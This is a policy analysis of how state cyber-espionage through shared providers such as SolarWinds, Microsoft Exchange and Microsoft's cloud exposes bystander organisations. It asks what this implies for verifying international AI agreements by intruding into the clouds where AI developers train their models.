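# Harm to third parties when states break into shared cloud infrastructure, and what it means for verifying AI agreements

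## Shared providers, state intrusions and third parties

States spy on one another through computer networks, and much of that spying passes through shared providers. A *shared provider* is a company whose software, cloud or network serves many separate customers, so one intrusion can reach all of them. Examples are software makers, email and cloud providers, web hosts and telephone carriers. A *third party* is anyone the intrusion exposes whom the intruder did not set out to reach. That includes the provider itself, its other customers, the people whose details are in the data, and states not involved in the dispute. Efforts to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) could also expose third parties, since a state that signs an agreement to limit AI might want to check on the other signatories by breaking into the clouds where they train and run their systems.

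In a small case from 2025, intruders used a shared server to reach users of Notepad++, a free text editor that programmers and IT staff use in many organisations. The server belonged to a hosting company and held the Notepad++ website alongside other clients' sites. The intruders entered it in June. According to the timeline in Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, they lost access to the server on 2 September but had valid credentials until 2 December, which could have let them keep redirecting some update requests. A few selected users received a malicious update instead of the real one. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found about a dozen attacked machines in its own data. They belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government body in the Philippines, a financial firm in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam.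 Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack* reports that researchers at the security firm Rapid7 blame Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, had earlier named a different Chinese group.

The intruders were after those users, and went through the host and the editor's developer to reach them. The server's other clients were bystanders. The host said its logs showed no sign that anyone had targeted them, according to TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers*. The dozen machines were *exploited*, meaning that the intruders entered them and acted there. By the host's account, the other clients were only *exposed*, meaning that the intruders could have entered their systems. That account rests on the host's reading of its own logs, which the clients had little means of checking.

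### How a cloud keeps its customers apart

Like that hosting company, a cloud provider rents out storage and computing over the internet, but on a vastly larger scale, so customers don't need to build their own data centres. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023), from DFRLab, a research unit of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over 65 per cent of the world market. Each of them runs hundreds of data centres and moves customers' work between machines. A customer whose data and computing sit on these shared systems is a *tenant*, and two tenants may be using the same physical computer without knowing of each other.

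Cloud providers separate their tenants mostly with software. *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020), guidance from the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, describes the main techniques. With *virtualisation*, a program called a hypervisor makes one physical machine behave like several, and each tenant sees only its own simulated computer. *Containers* are lighter packages that share the core of one operating system, so the barrier between them is weaker. Other software divides the network and storage by tenant.

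In January 2020, the NSA rated flaws in these barriers as rare and hard to exploit. It knew of no reported isolation failure in any major cloud, although researchers had broken out of both hypervisors and containers in demonstrations. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in a widely used Nvidia toolkit that allowed an escape from containers. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) cites this flaw as a danger to customers whichever cloud they rent from.

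An intruder who gets into the *control plane*, the provider's own systems for identity, allocation and management, may not have to break the barriers between tenants. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains the term in *Control planes and data planes*. When a customer starts a virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical host with room, connects the network, prepares the storage and issues the credentials. Once the machine is running, its ordinary work belongs to the *data plane*. Someone who controls the control plane can open, copy or shut down much of what runs in the data plane, depending on which parts they hold.

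In 2026, intruders broke into Cloud One, a US Air Force platform that uses four commercial clouds to run scores of applications. *Hackers breach US Air Force’s flagship Cloud One platform*, a Reuters account carried by The Times of Israel, cites one source who said the intruders had reached the platform's control plane, which the source likened to a universal remote. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were or whether they took anything. According to a later SecurityWeek report, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), the breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems. The case therefore illustrates how far an intrusion can reach, but does not prove any particular harm. Cloud One also serves a single military customer, whereas the same access in a commercial cloud would extend to thousands of unrelated customers.

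### Why one entry is cheaper than many

Suppose a spy wants the files of *k* organisations, all customers of one provider. Breaking into each separately costs *c* apiece. Breaking into the provider costs *P*, and picking each wanted customer out of the crowd costs a further *s*. The provider is the cheaper route whenever

*P* + *ks* < *kc*.

The total number of customers is not in that inequality. An intruder loses nothing by exposing another ten thousand bystanders, and third parties are affected for this reason more than because the intruder wants to harm them.

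A provider with more customers can afford better defenders, which raises *P*. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, argue that very few organisations can match the big clouds' security teams and that most are better off relying on them, even though depending on so few companies creates a systemic risk. A wide intrusion also gives more people a chance to notice it, so an intruder has a selfish reason to be selective. But *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, points out that ordinary networks have become harder to enter, which raises *c*, while many channels for building and delivering software still lack protection, which leaves *P* low.

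In September 2025 a state-sponsored intruder broke into the cloud service where customers of SonicWall, a firewall maker, kept backups of their firewall settings. SonicWall did not name the state. It first said the breach affected fewer than 5 per cent of customers, but later said it affected all of them, perhaps 500,000, according to TechRadar's *SonicWall blames state hackers for damaging data breach*. The files could contain network rules and, in some cases, credentials. SonicWall says that no customer's network was disrupted, but every customer had to assume that a foreign state might have its firewall settings.

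Tampered software updates hit even more bystanders for each intended target. In 2018 intruders used stolen ASUS certificates to push malicious code to nearly a million computers, according to Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, a survey of state attacks on software suppliers. They were after only 600 machines, so the code reached about 1,600 computers for every one sought. The year before, a tainted version of CCleaner, a clean-up tool, infected over two million computers, and the intruders sent a second, stealthier program to selected systems at 20 technology companies.

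The first program had already sent details of each of the other two million systems back to the intruders. Calling those systems only "exposed" would leave out this small amount of copying. There is no sharp line between exposure and exploitation, so any count of victims depends on where the counter draws it.

### Copying, disabling and checking

*Espionage* copies information, while *sabotage* alters or disables something. In a line about one Russian campaign, the Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust* project page distinguishes "stealing data" from "denying, disrupting, degrading, or destroying systems". The distinction depends on the operation's purpose. The Notepad++ intruders altered the software's updates, but apparently did so in order to spy.

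The line between spying and sabotage is less reassuring for third parties than it seems, because intruders can often use the same access for both. According to the Atlantic Council, Russian intruders who targeted energy companies in 2015 were learning how the facilities worked, and they also gained control of the interfaces that engineers use to operate circuit breakers. Saboteurs can also lose control of an attack. In 2017 Russian military hackers slipped destructive code, known as NotPetya, into an update of Ukrainian tax software. The code spread by itself far outside Ukraine, crippled firms such as Maersk, FedEx and Merck, and did over $10 billion of damage.

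*Verification by intrusion* would mean entering computer networks without consent to learn whether a state is keeping an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "verify" to mean being able to detect non-compliance, ideally early and reliably. Some of the methods it covers need the suspected state's permission. Others do not, and the paper calls these *national technical means* (NTM), an arms-control term for a state's own ways of checking a treaty from outside, such as satellites. The paper's list mentions electricity-grid data "obtained via espionage", but reading a power grid's records is very different from entering a cloud that holds many other people's work.

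Verification by intrusion is technically the same as espionage, but with a different motive. The provider's security staff would see an unknown intruder copying files and could not tell from the logs that the intruder was only checking whether a promise had been kept. Verification is worse for bystanders in one respect, because a state that wants to confirm there has been no violation has to keep looking where there may be nothing to find, whereas a spy can stop on finding the right document.

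### Who the third parties are

Six classes cover most cases. We can test them with a difficult example, in which a Kenyan insurer stores its records in an Irish data centre owned by an American cloud provider. A fourth state's intelligence service breaks into the provider to read the email of a ministry in a fifth state.

| Class | What the intrusion puts at risk | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its systems, the cost of repair, its customers' trust | The American company |
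| Other customers | Their data, credentials and running services | The Kenyan insurer and every other tenant |
| People in the data | Their privacy, and whatever follows if the data travels further | The policyholders |
| The state hosting the servers | Control over what foreign agencies do on its territory | Ireland |
| States whose citizens or agencies are customers | Official secrets, citizens' records, public services | Kenya |
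| International organisations | Files that many governments entrusted to them | Any that rents from the same provider |

The scheme mostly works, but the table has no place for the United States. It hosts none of the servers and may have no citizens among the customers, yet the intruder has broken into an American company that is subject to American law. The table also has no obvious row for Uganda if some of the policyholders are Ugandan, because they are customers of the insurer and have no dealings with the cloud provider. Both countries fit the broader term *uninvolved state*, which means a state that is neither the intruder nor the target. At least four such states are connected to the one small insurer in this example.

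These labels apply to a particular operation, so a country's label can change from one operation to the next. If the intruder had been after an American agency, the United States would be the target state. The American provider would still be a third party if the intruder wanted only to pass through its systems. If the intruder also wanted the provider's own source code, the provider would be a target too.

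The insurer may know very little of this. DFRLab uses the phrase "delegated control and visibility" for what customers give up when they move to a cloud. They no longer run the systems they depend on, and they can no longer see how those systems fail. A third party may therefore not learn of its exposure unless the provider tells it.

People often call such bystander countries "neutral", meaning only that they have taken no side. In the law of armed conflict, a neutral state is one that stays out of a war between others and thereby acquires particular rights and duties. Most of the spying described here happens in peacetime, when no state is neutral in that legal sense. "Uninvolved" is therefore the better word outside war, because "neutral" could imply a legal protection that may not exist.

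### States of every camp

States on more than one side have been linked to such intrusions. The Atlantic Council's researchers collected publicly reported cases of *software supply-chain attacks*, in which an intruder tampers with software, or with its delivery, before it reaches the user. In July 2020 they counted at least 27 by states, a figure that Schneier (2020) repeated in *Survey of Supply Chain Attacks*, along with the list of countries. The fuller account in *Deep impact* attributes eleven to China and five to Russia, and links three to the United States and one each to North Korea, Iran, India, Egypt and Vietnam. The remaining three look like the work of states, but nobody has attributed them to a particular one. The three linked to the United States are Stuxnet, a sabotage program that many attribute to the United States and Israel jointly, and two campaigns by the Equation Group,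 a hacking team tied to Washington.

PassFreely, an Equation Group campaign, bypassed the login checks on Oracle database servers and gave access to SWIFT's authentication. SWIFT is a shared provider whose messaging network banks around the world use to arrange transfers.

The count can't support a ranking. The Atlantic Council calls its dataset a lower bound and warns that it overrepresents the countries that security researchers usually watch, especially China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and underrepresents developing countries. The researchers themselves describe the attribution to Iran as weak, and the link between China and the CCleaner attack is speculation. The count also predates the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign and the Microsoft Exchange intrusions. By October 2021, Herr, Loomis and colleagues (2021) had raised it to at least 32 in *Breaking Trust*. *Software supply chain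 security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the full dataset grew from 82 attacks of all kinds in the 2020 edition to 168 in the 2023 edition.

The Atlantic Council argues that American operations differ from others because lawyers and clearance procedures restrain how the United States picks its targets, though it concedes that the distinction blurs where officials ignore or stretch the rules. Its figures partly support this argument. The second Equation Group campaign infected 500 devices and the CCleaner operation infected two million, but these are only two operations out of 27. Even a strict clearance procedure inside the intruder's government also gives a bank in a third country no say in the decision.

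### The question for AI agreements

AI developers are tenants too, training and running their models on rented clouds. According to the Atlantic Council's 2026 brief, storage services hold the training data and the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces, and in effect the model itself), logging services record activity, and identity services control who can access any of it. A *hyperscale AI cloud*, a very large commercial cloud that rents AI chips to developers, also serves ordinary customers. A state that broke into one to check on a rival's training runs could therefore be breaking into a cloud that the Kenyan insurer also uses.

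Past campaigns support using intrusion to verify AI agreements if they show that intruders can take what they came for and leave everyone else alone, as the Notepad++ host believes they did on its server. They count against it if third parties were harmed anyway, through the cost of repairs, bulk copying of data, or *follow-on exploitation*, in which other states or criminals use an opening that the first intruder made or revealed. NotPetya shows the danger of follow-on exploitation, since it spread around the world partly through attack code stolen from American intelligence.

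## Selective and indiscriminate access in the SolarWinds and Exchange campaigns

Two large espionage campaigns came to light in the winter of 2020–21, a Russian one through the software company SolarWinds and a Chinese one through Microsoft's Exchange email software. Each exposed thousands of organisations to a foreign intelligence service. The Russian intruders ignored nearly all of them, while the Chinese intruders entered as many as they could. Comparing the two campaigns helps show how much an intruder's restraint protects third parties.

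An intrusion is *selective* if the intruder chooses which of the systems it can reach to act on, and *indiscriminate* if the intruder acts on all of them. Even a selective intruder may have opened a way into every customer of a shared provider, so it helps to ask separately how many organisations were exposed, how many the intruder exploited, and whether anyone else could use the opening. If an intruder exposed ten thousand firms and exploited ten, most of the damage could still come from a criminal gang that found the same way in.

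### How a tampered update reached its targets

SolarWinds, based in Texas, sells Orion, a program organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Orion has to connect to much of the network it manages. An intruder inside Orion can therefore move to other systems without attracting notice, as Liang and Kerttunen point out in *SolarWinds*, a case study for a European database of cyber incidents.

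Investigators found that the intruders had taken over a SolarWinds employee's remote-access account by January 2019, but not how they first got in. In September 2019 the intruders added test code to Orion as a trial run. In February 2020 they inserted a *backdoor*, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access. They did this before SolarWinds compiled and signed the software, so the backdoor went out as part of a genuine product. Customers could download the tampered updates from late March to early June.

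Once a customer had installed the update, the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the system and tried to contact computers the intruders controlled. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the intruders used this information to decide whether to go further. If a customer interested them, they installed more malware and worked through a second backdoor, which made their activity harder to trace to Orion. They then stole credentials, moved across the network and read email.

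The SolarWinds intruders permanently disabled their own access to 99 per cent of their potential victims by sending a "kill switch", according to *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021).

Some of this restraint may have had a practical cause. *Security Advisory 2020-060* (2020), from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, noted that the backdoor had to be exploited manually, and took this as a sign that the intruders meant to use it on chosen targets. Manual work also takes staff time, so an intelligence service with 18,000 possible victims and a limited number of operators has to choose among them, whether or not it cares about bystanders.

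The US Justice Department noticed something odd by May 2020 and told CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, but SolarWinds, Microsoft and the security company FireEye could not detect the backdoor at that stage. FireEye found suspicious activity in its own network in November. It disclosed that breach on 8 December and told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December, and the news became public the next day. CISA immediately ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion. Microsoft and other companies redirected traffic away from the internet domain the intruders were using, which made the malicious code ineffective, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021).

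By then the earliest recipients had been running the backdoor for more than eight months, and thousands of recipients had not noticed it. The company that raised the alarm was one the intruders had gone on to exploit, and its business is investigating intrusions.

In January 2021 American agencies called the SolarWinds campaign "likely" Russian. In April the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) attributed it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and reported that US intelligence had high confidence in that judgement. Russia denies involvement.

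### Reconciling the SolarWinds counts

Published figures for the SolarWinds campaign range from under 100 to 33,000, mostly because they measure different things. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cyber official, gave the most familiar count of organisations actually compromised at a February 2021 press conference reported by MeriTalk.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
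|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | Orion customers | Liang and Kerttunen |
| Nearly 18,000 | Customers that could have received a tampered update | SolarWinds' estimate, in GAO |
| More than 16,000 | Computer systems the SVR could have spied on or disrupted | White House |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers the intruders actually compromised | SolarWinds' estimate, in GAO |
| Nine, and about 100 | US federal agencies, and private companies, compromised | Neuberger, in MeriTalk |

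The two large figures look inconsistent. Every customer has at least one computer system, so 18,000 customers should mean at least 18,000 systems. BloombergQuint's *The Facts and Mystery About Russia’s SolarWinds Hack* attributes one figure to the company and the other to the government. The White House was probably counting something narrower. Some customers may have received the update without installing it, and Liang and Kerttunen note that the intruders could select a customer only if its server was also connected to the internet. The White House did not explain its method, so this is only a guess.

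The small figures differ too. SolarWinds counted its own customers, whereas Neuberger counted victims of the whole campaign. BloombergQuint reports that CISA had evidence the intruders also got in by methods other than the Orion backdoor. Alperovitch and Ward mention both another supplier, Mimecast, and an unnamed reseller of Microsoft services. Some of Neuberger's 100 companies may therefore never have installed the tampered update. In a later statement, reported in FCW's *White House stands down groups tackling SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*, she still put the number of exploited organisations outside government at 100.

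Nine agencies and about 100 companies make 109 known victims. Set against 18,000 recipients, that is

109 / 18,000 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent,

which is about one recipient in 165. Using the White House's 16,000 instead gives 0.7 per cent, and using SolarWinds' "fewer than 100" gives less than 0.6 per cent. The ratio mixes units, and some of its numerator may not belong with its denominator. But every version comes out below 1 per cent, and this fits Alperovitch and Ward's claim that the intruders shut themselves out of 99 per cent of potential victims. On these figures, SolarWinds was a highly selective operation.

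The percentage leaves out victims outside the United States. Security Affairs' *6 out of 11 EU agencies running Solarwinds Orion software were hacked* reports that 14 EU bodies ran Orion (despite the 11 in its headline) and that the intruders breached six. "Breached" may be too strong, because according to The Record's *SolarWinds hack affected six EU agencies*, CERT-EU confirmed that six bodies had received the update but did not specify whether the intruders then installed anything else. CERT-EU did find a "significant impact" at some of the six, and some breaches of personal data. Liang and Kerttunen apply "significant impact" to all six, and add a "low single digit number" of British public bodies. Including all of these would barely change the percentage, but the EU cases matter because EU institutions work on behalf of 27 governments, so a single breach can expose many uninvolved states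 at once.

It also wrongly treats the remaining 99 per cent as untouched. The backdoor collected information about the systems it landed on, and at least some of those systems sent that information back before the intruders decided whether to go further. As with CCleaner, the intruders had to copy a little data from many bystanders to find their targets.

Some recipients could never establish which group they were in. GAO collected answers from 23 civilian agencies. Five had seen unusual activity on their networks, fourteen had not, and four did not answer or thought the question did not apply. When CISA asked whether they had kept enough records to know what had happened, eleven said yes and six said no. GAO's totals don't show how many of those six were among the fourteen that had seen nothing unusual, but for any that were, seeing nothing unusual is weak evidence that nothing happened.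 According to Liang and Kerttunen, many affected public organisations in the United States and the EU lacked the network logs needed to work out what the intruders had taken.

The 109 victims included the State, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments. The intruders had complete access to files and email at the agencies and companies they entered, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021), which reports a briefing by Neuberger. Other victims were technology companies with customers of their own, so counting each company as one victim understates how many people depended on it. The intruders viewed some of Microsoft's source code. They also stole the tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defences, and saw information identifying some of its government customers. They could have used the software makers among the victims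 to start another campaign of the same kind.

### Exchange and the rush before the patch

Exchange Server is email and calendar software that many organisations run on their own machines, outside Microsoft's cloud. Because these separate machines run the same code, a flaw in Exchange can let intruders into the mail server of any organisation that uses it. In early 2021 intruders were using four *zero-day* flaws, meaning flaws that have no fix yet because the maker did not know about them. GAO dates the first known use to January. That July the White House attributed the operations to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, again with high confidence.

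In Alperovitch and Ward's account, the Exchange campaign probably began as limited espionage against sensitive networks. In late February, China learned that Microsoft would release a patch in early March. The intruders then scanned practically the whole internet for vulnerable servers and broke into the ones they found before the owners could install the patch.

The approaching patch changed the intruders' incentives. Before late February, a broad attack would have risked revealing flaws that were valuable only while nobody knew about them. After that, the flaws were about to lose much of their value anyway, so the intruders had little reason to stay quiet. They could break into servers automatically, leave a way back in, and decide later which owners were interesting. They no longer had to pick out each target in advance, which is one of the few things that limits an operation of this kind.

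The number of Exchange servers the intruders entered is less certain than the number of SolarWinds victims. According to GAO, Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk, but this figure measures exposure. The British government joined in blaming China in July 2021 and said the attacks had affected over a quarter of a million servers, but "affected" could cover both exposure and exploitation. Alperovitch and Ward refer to tens of thousands of weakened networks. By 10 March 2021, ESET, a Slovak security company, had found programs left by the intruders on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, counting only those its own products could detect. Even the lowest of these figures is about fifty times the number of known SolarWinds victims, although it counts servers and the SolarWinds figure counts organisations.

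### What the Exchange intruders left open

The leftover programs were *web shells*, small scripts that let someone control a server remotely. Many lacked a strong password, so another intruder who found one could sometimes use it. Microsoft's patch fixed the original flaws but did not remove web shells, so an organisation could install the update promptly, believe it was safe, and still have a web shell on its mail server that intruders could use.

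Other attackers could also exploit Exchange servers without the web shells. In March 2021 a White House official told reporters that criminals start reverse-engineering a critical patch as soon as it is released, to find the flaw it fixes and attack anyone who has not installed it. The official said owners had "hours, not days" to patch vulnerable servers. Any important patch creates this danger, whoever found the flaw, so it would be unfair to blame the Chinese intruders for all of it. But they were directly responsible for the web shells, which also endangered owners who had patched.

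ESET reported on 10 March that at least ten hacking groups, most of them known for espionage, had used the Exchange flaws, and that several had begun before the patch came out. Those early groups had no patch to study, so they must have found the flaws independently or obtained them from someone who already had them. Within two weeks of the patch, criminals were also using the flaws to install ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

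On 12 March, Alperovitch and Ward predicted a "massive surge" of ransomware attacks on vulnerable servers. The official record gives only limited support for that forecast. On 19 April the White House stood down its emergency groups for both campaigns, and Neuberger cited "vastly increased patching and reduction in victims". None of the 24 main federal agencies reported a major incident related to Exchange. But Alperovitch and Ward were mainly worried about small and medium-sized organisations, which federal incident reports do not cover.

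By April many owners had still not removed the web shells on their computers. On 13 April the US Justice Department announced that a federal court in Texas had authorised the FBI to do it for them. The FBI copied and deleted web shells from hundreds of computers in the United States by sending commands through the shells. It did not install the patch or look for other malicious software, and the court allowed it to act before telling the owners. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) later described the aim as preventing compromised systems from being used for ransomware and other attacks.

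The FBI operation also entered bystanders' computers without their prior consent, but unlike in the original intrusion, a judge had approved the entry, the task was narrow, and the government announced it afterwards. The court order limited the cleanup to computers in the United States, so owners in other countries had to rely on themselves or their own governments.

In the same press call, an official said that the US government had found further flaws in Exchange and immediately told Microsoft, and contrasted this with China's behaviour. Reporting the flaws favoured third parties, since a spy agency gives up a possible way in when it does so. The United States hasn't always made that choice, as the stolen American attack code in NotPetya showed.

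### SharePoint in 2025

Something similar happened in July 2025 with SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. As with Exchange, only the copies that organisations ran on their own servers were vulnerable. Microsoft's first patch did not fully fix the flaws, and the company had to issue emergency updates after a wave of break-ins. Eye Security, the Dutch company that raised the alarm, put the number of victims at about 400 within a week.

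Microsoft blamed three groups. It described two, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state actors. It believed, with less certainty, that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China, but it could not confidently determine that group's aims. Storm-2603 used its access to install Warlock ransomware.

Four hundred is far fewer than the Exchange estimates, but ransomware appeared within days of the main wave of break-ins, so owners had little time to respond. As with the web shells, patching alone did not end the exposure. Intruders had copied cryptographic keys from some servers, and anyone holding those keys could return after the fix was installed unless the owner had replaced them too. The line between state spying and crime is also less clear than in the Exchange case, because Microsoft could not tell whether Storm-2603 was engaged in spying or crime.

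### Was SolarWinds "quite responsible"?

Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, and Ward, his colleague at a Washington policy organisation, argue that the SolarWinds operation was "highly targeted and even quite responsible". The intruders exploited only a small share of the networks open to them, gave up their access to the rest, and did not set out to destroy or alter data. Alperovitch and Ward write that American agencies would have been proud of such an operation and have run similar ones. They conclude that the United States should treat SolarWinds as ordinary espionage, responding with measures such as expulsions and prosecutions, and should respond more severely to the Exchange campaign. Punishing restrained and reckless intrusions equally would give future intruders less reason to show restraint.

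The Biden administration disagreed with Alperovitch and Ward about SolarWinds. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the campaign deserved sanctions when the United States and its allies also spy through computer networks. An official called the campaign "reckless and unacceptable" for three reasons: it was very broad, an intruder can move from spying to disruption faster than a defender can react, and private victims bore unusually high costs in dealing with it. The second reason particularly worried officials because of Russia's record. The penalties were the reverse of what Alperovitch and Ward had recommended. Russia received sanctions in April 2021, in a package that also covered election interference, while China received a joint public accusation in July without sanctions.

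The point about incentives seems right as far as punishment is concerned. A government can think that the SolarWinds campaign wronged thousands of bystanders and still want to punish the Exchange campaign more. That would still reward restraint without calling the more restrained operation responsible.

The argument from restraint is weaker as an excuse for the breadth of the entry. Alperovitch and Ward doubt that the intruders acted out of goodwill. An intruder that exploits fewer networks is likely to go unnoticed for longer, and by some estimates the Russians kept access to their chosen networks for nearly nine months. The motive makes no immediate difference to a company that the intruders passed over, but it matters a great deal for predicting what an intruder will do next, because restraint that depends on secrecy may end when secrecy stops being useful. By Alperovitch and Ward's account,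 this happened with Exchange, where a limited operation became indiscriminate within days of the intruders learning about the patch. Recipients of the Orion update had no assurance that the SVR would not do the same.

The recipients also had no way of knowing that the intruders had spared them. An organisation that found the tampered update in December 2020 knew that a foreign intelligence service might have had access for months. The kill switch had closed the backdoor in most cases, but it did not prove that nobody had used the backdoor first. CISA sorted federal agencies' networks into three categories. A network belonged in the middle one, below those with evidence of further intrusion, only if the agency had shown through forensic work that the backdoor had at most made its initial contact with the intruders. Agencies that had run the affected versions had to disconnect them, examine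 their systems, and then rebuild or upgrade. An agency without good records could not easily show that its network belonged in the middle category, even if the intruders had never taken any interest in it.

Selecting targets is good evidence of what the intruders intended and limits how much they take, but recipients still have to do much of the work of investigating and rebuilding. The intruders' restraint is a separate issue from what that work costs and whether exposure without proven theft counts as a harm.

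Alperovitch and Ward's main precedent does not settle the issue either. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and for more than thirty years American intelligence worked with its executives to weaken the machines so that it could read customers' messages. Alperovitch and Ward regard this as essentially the same kind of operation as SolarWinds. Both spied on customers through their supplier, but Crypto AG's customers were foreign militaries and diplomatic services, whose messages an intelligence agency would want to read. Most of SolarWinds' 18,000 recipients were of no evident interest to the SVR. The precedent shows that the United States has also corrupted a supplier's products, which makes American complaints about the method awkward, but it offers much less support for exposing thousands of organisations to reach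 about a hundred.

Intruders can sometimes limit whom they break into, as the Notepad++ intruders did by choosing who received their update. The SolarWinds intruders put their code into the product before it left the company, so every customer who took one of those updates got the backdoor. They may not have had a workable way to reach only the customers they wanted, since that would have required control over delivery as well as production. If so, they could reach their targets through SolarWinds only by giving other customers the backdoor too, and the SVR chose to do that, exposing some 18,000 organisations without their knowledge.

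## Intrusions into cloud providers themselves

SolarWinds and Exchange customers ran the affected software on their own machines, so they could disconnect or patch it and search their records for signs of an intruder. When a customer's email sits in a provider's cloud, the provider runs the software, so only the provider can repair it. The provider also keeps most of the records that would reveal an intruder, and the customer may see only those its contract covers.

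Cloud providers do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without customers doing anything, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a group of US officials and private experts that examined major incidents, warned that nondisclosure makes it hard for customers to judge the risks of relying on a cloud.

### One key for every mailbox

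In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mail in Exchange Online, the version of Exchange that Microsoft hosts in its cloud. The Board describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The intruders had one of Microsoft's *signing keys*, so they didn't need anyone's password.

When someone signs in to a cloud mail service, the provider's identity system checks the password and issues a *token*, a digital pass that the person's browser presents to the mail service. The identity system signs the token with a secret number called the signing key. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public number and, if the signature is valid, opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make a working token in another person's name.

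The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old. Because of a separate flaw, company and government mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the intruders could open practically any Exchange Online account in the world.

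The intruders did this without breaking the barriers between tenants. Those barriers protect tenants from each other, but they have to let the provider through, because it signs in every tenant's users and keeps every tenant's mail running. An intruder with the provider's key gets the same access, so a tenant could have secured its own systems perfectly and still have been exposed to Storm-0558.

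### Whom the intruders reached

Storm-0558 broke into accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 personal accounts of people linked to them. The US victims included the State and Commerce departments, the House of Representatives, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State visited Beijing.

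The organisations outside the United States included four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational institutions, which would be half of the 22. At least 391 of the personal accounts were American, leaving at most 112, or 22 per cent, elsewhere. The Board links the others to Western Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and the Middle East, but Britain is the only foreign country it names. Microsoft warned 63 prominent people there. The Board did not learn why the intruders chose their British victims.

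Many of these people were probably targets. The third parties were the people who had written to them and the other Exchange Online customers whose mailboxes the key could have opened. Microsoft believes that the intruders limited themselves, weighing what they wanted to read against the chance of being caught. They could have entered far more accounts than the SolarWinds intruders, but exploited a far smaller share of those within reach.

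The Board's deputy chair was Dmitri Alperovitch, who had called the SolarWinds operation "quite responsible" three years earlier. The Board did not make a similar judgment about Storm-0558's restraint. It mainly criticized Microsoft, concluding that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

### How one customer noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail, and the next day an alert they had designed, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

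The alert relied on a log of access to individual mailboxes, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought one. The licence alone would not have been enough, since the State Department's team had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like. The Board heard that few organisations studied this log closely and that smaller ones would find it difficult to do so.

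Microsoft switched on the extra logging for known victims, but customers without the licence could not get earlier records because Microsoft had not collected them. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft at first dated the data theft to 21 June, but later supplied records showing that the intruders had been inside since 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty, because British victims lacked the logs needed to check what Microsoft told them. It spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft initially suspected that the intruders had stolen tokens from the devices.

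Individual victims were even more dependent on Microsoft, and some mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email asking him to change his password and suspected fraud. He changed the password without using the email's link, and a month later the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account. Legal limits on sharing customers' details, meant to protect their privacy, also prevented Microsoft from telling government agencies which employees had had personal email stolen, and this delayed help to those employees. Microsoft suggested that the US government obtain a warrant.

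In late June Microsoft revoked the key, which shut the intruders out of all the mailboxes at once. Almost immediately, it saw them trying to get back in by sending deceptive emails. In 2021, by contrast, the owners of Exchange servers each had to clean up separately. A cloud intrusion can expose many more customers, but the provider can also close the opening for all of them without waiting for them to act.

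### How the key was lost

The Board could not establish how or when Storm-0558 got the key, because Microsoft did not know. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still investigating nine months later. It believes, though it has no direct evidence, that the theft was probably connected to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group entered its corporate network through an engineer's account.

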